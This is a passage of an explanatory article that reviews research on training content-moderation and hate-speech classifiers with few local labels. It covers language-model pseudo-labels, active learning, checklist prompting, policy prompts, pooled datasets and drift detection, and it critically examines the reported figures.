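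The 10-point gap may overstate what Llama's labels contribute. BERT passed over its training data three times in batches of 64, so it got at most 18 training steps with 200 human labels and several times as many with thousands of pseudo-labelled posts. Mosbach and colleagues found that BERT runs on small datasets often failed because they had too few training steps, and Shubeli and colleagues did not try training longer on the human labels alone.

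The first 200 human labels added less than a point to what BERT had learned from Llama, so a site with only 200 labels would probably get more from them as a test set. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of 278,000 German comments on political TikTok videos, similarly concludes that people remain essential for evaluation. In that study, classifiers trained on labels from a language model beat those trained on human labels at about a tenth of the cost, both with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and with an open model.

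### Choosing which posts to label

The NaijaHate researchers used active learning to choose which tweets people would label next. Shubeli and colleagues compared random selection with four rules of two kinds. Two invented posts illustrate the two kinds. For post A, the models' estimates of the chance that it is hateful differ widely, at 0.2 from BERT and 0.9 from Llama. For post B, both estimates are 0.5.

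- A disagreement rule picks the post on which the two models differ most. One measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averages how far each prediction lies from their midpoint. It is 0.28 for A and 0 for B, so people would label A.
- An uncertainty rule picks the post on which one model is least sure. The usual measure is entropy, −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the model's probability. Llama's entropy is 0.33 for A and 0.69 for B, so people would label B.

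Llama's label was wrong for 39.7% of the posts chosen by disagreement, against 25.5% of those chosen at random. But the choice of rule hardly affected the average score. With 200 labels, all the rules were within a point of each other, and with 2,000 they ranged from 0.899 to 0.906. The disagreement rule scored about 3 points higher than random choice on the transfers to HatEval and nearly 2 points lower on the one from Davidson to HateXplain.

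Selecting posts by uncertainty helped more clearly on HateXplain. When people labelled the posts on which Llama's predictions were least certain, BERT overtook Llama after 800 labels. With randomly chosen posts, BERT needed 1,200 labels in one transfer and 1,600 in the other.

Hateful posts are unusually easy to find in these pools because they make up between 41% and 53% of the posts. A random sample of 200 contains about 90 of them. On a forum where 3% of comments are toxic, annotators would have to read about 3,000 random comments to find 90 toxic ones, so careful selection of which comments to label should matter much more there.

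### How OpenAI searched for rare cases

OpenAI had this problem when it built the first version of its moderation service, the one that later missed most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that 0.04% of sampled prompts concerned self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. They combined three ways of choosing texts for people to label:

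- random texts, so that part of the data still resembled the real traffic
- texts that the current model scored above a threshold
- texts that the current model scored close to 0.5

To test this, they started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round the model scored 500,000 production texts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the chosen texts fell into at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of the same size. Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many cases, depending on the category. The factor of 22 is for hateful threats, where active learning found roughly 40 cases and the random sample 2, so the true factor could easily be half or double that.

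They also measured how well public data prepares a model for real traffic. Users' prompts were much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in public datasets. The table gives average precision on production texts as Markov and colleagues added data to the training set:

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic ones | Plus 60,000 labelled production texts |
|---|---|---|---|
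| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

The production texts helped most, although they were the smallest addition. Before the team had those labels, it got part of the gain from unlabelled traffic through domain adversarial training. In this method, a second component tries to tell from the model's internal representation whether a text is public or from production, and training penalises the model when that component succeeds. With public data alone, this raised the score for self-harm from 0.06 to 0.28. After the 60,000 production labels were added, the method raised the self-harm score by about a point and lowered the hate score by 2.5 points.

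Markov and colleagues warn that academic datasets can help at first but hurt once a team has enough labels of its own. They don't measure the harm, but they give an example. Their model learned to score texts containing "#" as hateful, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets from academic datasets. This is the same kind of shortcut as "football" in Waseem and Hovy's corpus.

They also give a cheap check for wrong labels that a small site could copy. They split the labelled data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. Where a model's prediction differed from the label, an auditor checked a sample, and if more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

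### Where the language model's labels fail

In the 2026 experiments, BERT learned from Llama's confident labels, which were often wrong. Human labels contradicted 7.3% of them on Davidson's dataset, 24.2% on HatEval and 35.2% on HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of these errors were false alarms. The prompts probably contributed, since all ten questions contain the word "offensive" and several tell Llama to count offensive language as hate speech, whereas HateXplain's annotators treated offensive posts as a separate class.

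ROC AUC does not show most of this problem because it measures only ranking, and hateful posts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. If hateful posts are as common among the confident ones as in the test set (41%), Llama labelled about three quarters of the confident ones hateful. A site using the usual threshold of 0.5 would have flagged a very large number of harmless posts, and it would have needed human labels to notice.

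Combining Llama's labels with human ones also failed on HatEval's official test set. In their main experiment, Shubeli and colleagues had used a test set split from HatEval's training data. On the official one, Llama scored 0.763, while BERT with Llama's labels and 2,000 human ones scored 0.657 and 0.683. Earlier work had found that tweets with certain hashtags and terms are labelled "hateful" at different rates in the official training and test sets. The 2,000 human labels therefore taught BERT patterns in the training tweets that did not hold for the test tweets. A site takes the same risk if it labels last year's comments, or only those that users reported.

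On ToxiGen's machine-generated statements, the teacher model, Llama, scored 0.915, and no combination of its labels with human labels matched it. The best combination, which used 2,000 human labels, scored 0.868. Human labels alone gave 0.80, so Llama's labels still helped.

Adding labels from a weak teacher model made the classifiers worse. OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, scored 0.357 on ToxiGen, which is worse than guessing, yet 61% of its labels passed the confidence filter. The best BERT models trained on these labels and 2,000 human ones averaged 0.55, compared with 0.80 from human labels alone. Shubeli and colleagues point out that testing the teacher on a small labelled sample beforehand could have shown how weak it was.

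The test posts may also have been in the teachers' pretraining data. This can't be checked for Llama, but OLMo's pretraining data is public. It contains, in whole or in part, between 34% and 60% of the test texts from each of the three main datasets, though mostly without their labels. ToxiGen provides a cleaner test, because Shubeli and colleagues removed from it every statement they could find in OLMo's data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored 0.870 on the remaining statements, about the same as its 0.873 on the main datasets, so memorised texts are unlikely to explain most of its performance.

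### Asking ten questions

A site can also have a language model describe each comment, and use the local labels only to learn how to turn those descriptions into decisions. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses ten yes/no questions based on legal definitions and platform rules, such as whether the text targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises people, threatens harm, or endorses the hateful message rather than quoting it. The language model answers each question separately and does not decide whether the text is hate speech.

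A small decision tree then learns from labelled posts which answers should count. For a post that denounces racism and quotes a slur, the path might show that the post contains a slur, that the speaker doesn't endorse it, and that there is no threat, so the post is classified as not hateful. Anyone can read the path and see why the system reached its decision.

The checklist questions worked much better than asking directly. When Girón and colleagues asked Mistral 24B, an open model, whether each post in HateXplain was hate speech, its ROC AUC was 0.625. With the checklist and trees trained on other datasets, it was 0.802. Most of the other models improved too, but the smallest, with a billion parameters, gained almost nothing and sometimes got worse.

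The results are mixed compared with fine-tuning. The table gives the mean ROC AUC on datasets other than the one used for training. Measuring Hate Speech is a large collection of social media comments, and Stormfront contains posts from a white supremacist forum.

| Trained on | Checklist with Mistral 24B | Fine-tuned Mistral 24B | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
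| HateXplain | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Stormfront | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The checklist looks best with Mistral 24B, but the 0.66 in the second row seems to come from a failed training run, because a much smaller Mistral scored 0.86 in the same test. Across eight models and three training sets, fine-tuning scored higher in 16 of 24 comparisons.

Girón and colleagues emphasise a relative score, which is each model's ROC AUC on a new dataset divided by its ROC AUC on its own dataset. The checklist usually scores higher on this measure, but partly because its in-domain scores are lower, which raises the ratio. One fine-tuned model had a relative score of 194% even though its in-domain ROC AUC was 0.15, meaning it ranked posts mostly backwards.

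The checklist could suit a site with few labels, since its ten yes/no answers allow only 1,024 combinations, which leaves the tree little to learn. But the researchers trained their trees on full training sets and did not test how few labels would be enough. The method is also slow. Mistral 24B took 1.24 seconds per text on one graphics card, or about 70,000 a day, which is enough for a newspaper's comment section but not for a large platform.

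### Written rules or past decisions

A site with moderation rules can put them in the prompt, and it can also show the model some of its past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared these two approaches on ModerationBench, 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images, that they labelled by hand under Bluesky's policy. The policy covers pornography, self-harm and graphic images as well as rudeness, threats and intolerance. A quarter of the posts are a random sample, of which 2.7% broke the rules.

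The models received either Bluesky's full policy of about 3,000 words or the label definitions with ten earlier decisions for each label and ten safe posts. On the random sample, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Gemma 4, an open model, scored 0.52 with the policy and 0.47 with the examples. Bluesky's own moderation system had an F1 of 0.22, because it missed 88% of the harmful posts.

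Detailed rules improved the results mainly by making the models flag fewer posts. With only the 242 words of label definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding rules about what counts as a violation and what is an exception roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Typical examples, meaning posts close to the average for their label, worked best. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review made the models flag too much. Because the examples contain images, Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with them, and the bill for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was 32 times higher.

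These results suggest that a site should write down its rules before it pays for training labels. The evidence is thin on the most important point, though, because the random sample contains only about 27 harmful posts. Gemini's recall of 0.67 is therefore uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, and the test can't separate 0.60 from 0.59. Written rules also don't remove disagreement. When Gemma 4 and another open model gave different labels, two of the researchers judged which label was better, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27).

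Guard models applied Bluesky's policy poorly. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 with that policy and 0.14 with its own list of harms, while the general model it comes from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed list makes a model hard to steer. They did not test prompt tuning, which worked with 80 examples in the PaLM experiments and might adapt such a model better than instructions do.

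### One model for 36 datasets

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) took pooling much further than earlier work. They turned 36 English datasets, including ToxiCR's code reviews, into about 650,000 questions and answers, keeping each dataset's labels. They fine-tuned one open 4-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3, on all of them. The resulting model, HIPPO, averaged 70.3 out of 100 (mostly macro-F1) on 17 test tasks, compared with 68.0 when the same model was trained separately for each dataset.

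A site with no labels would be in the position of a dataset that the researchers left out of training. They tested this for each of the nine datasets behind the 17 tasks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, question only | 50.4 |
| All datasets except the one in the test | 56.4 |
| All datasets | 70.3 |

Labels from the other 35 datasets added 6 points on average, and the dataset's own labels added another 14. The nine local training sets aren't small, with between about 4,000 and 160,000 examples each. The comparison therefore shows that outside labels don't replace local ones, but not how many local labels HIPPO needs.

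In 6 of the 17 tasks, training on the other datasets made the model worse than no training. Three of these tasks involve deciding whether a post is "targeted". HatEval's guidelines count only attacks on an individual, while other datasets also count attacks on groups, so the model learned a different rule from the extra data, an example of concept shift.

On the main task of HatEval's official test set, the Qwen model scored 58.1 without training on the task and 55.7 after training on HatEval's own training set. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, also without training on the task, scored 66.8. Two teams using different models have now found that training on HatEval's labels can lower scores on its official test.

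### Updating when the comments change

Local labels go out of date as people invent new insults and pick new targets. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that collects new labels only when it detects a change. It compares recent comments with a reference set on five measures: the overall text, the share of attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, its average toxicity score, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. If any measure passes its threshold, the system updates a small RoBERTa model on 800 examples selected from toxic comments the model is likely to miss, harmless ones it is likely to flag, and borderline cases.

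On later Civil Comments, the text monitor reached only 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.30, but a 3-percentage-point rise in the share of identity attacks set off an alarm. The text monitor also stayed below its threshold in the shift from Wikipedia comments to DynaHate, at 0.28. A site that monitored only the overall text would have missed both changes. Both tests involved a real shift, so they don't show how often the monitors would raise a false alarm.

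Updating the model raised recall on toxic comments from 0.845 to 0.878 on Civil Comments and from 0.711 to 0.852 on DynaHate. Macro-F1 barely changed, rising from 0.815 to 0.823 on Civil Comments and from 0.533 to 0.534 on DynaHate. The new threshold may explain most of the recall gain on DynaHate. Xin and colleagues set every threshold to reach a recall of 0.85, but they used Wikipedia comments to set the old model's threshold and DynaHate posts to set the updated model's. They did not test the old model with a new threshold.

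The advantage of carefully selecting the 800 examples is also doubtful, because the paper's figures for random selection are inconsistent. On Civil Comments, a random selection with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments gave a recall of 0.850, lower than the careful selection. But the paper also reports the share of all comments that are toxic and missed, which should equal (1 − recall) × the share of toxic comments. For the old model and the careful selection, the two figures fit a test set that is half toxic. For the random selection, the missed share of 0.050 would imply a recall of 0.90 on that test set. The same problem occurs on DynaHate. If the missed shares are correct, random selection caught more toxic comments than careful selection in both tests.

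Selecting the examples doesn't save labels either, because comments have to be labelled before anyone can pick out the toxic ones the model would miss. For DynaHate, the researchers used 3,000 labelled posts, half to choose the 800 examples and half to set the threshold. A site whose model starts to miss abuse can first try a new threshold on a few hundred newly labelled comments, and retrain only if no threshold gives an acceptable balance of errors.
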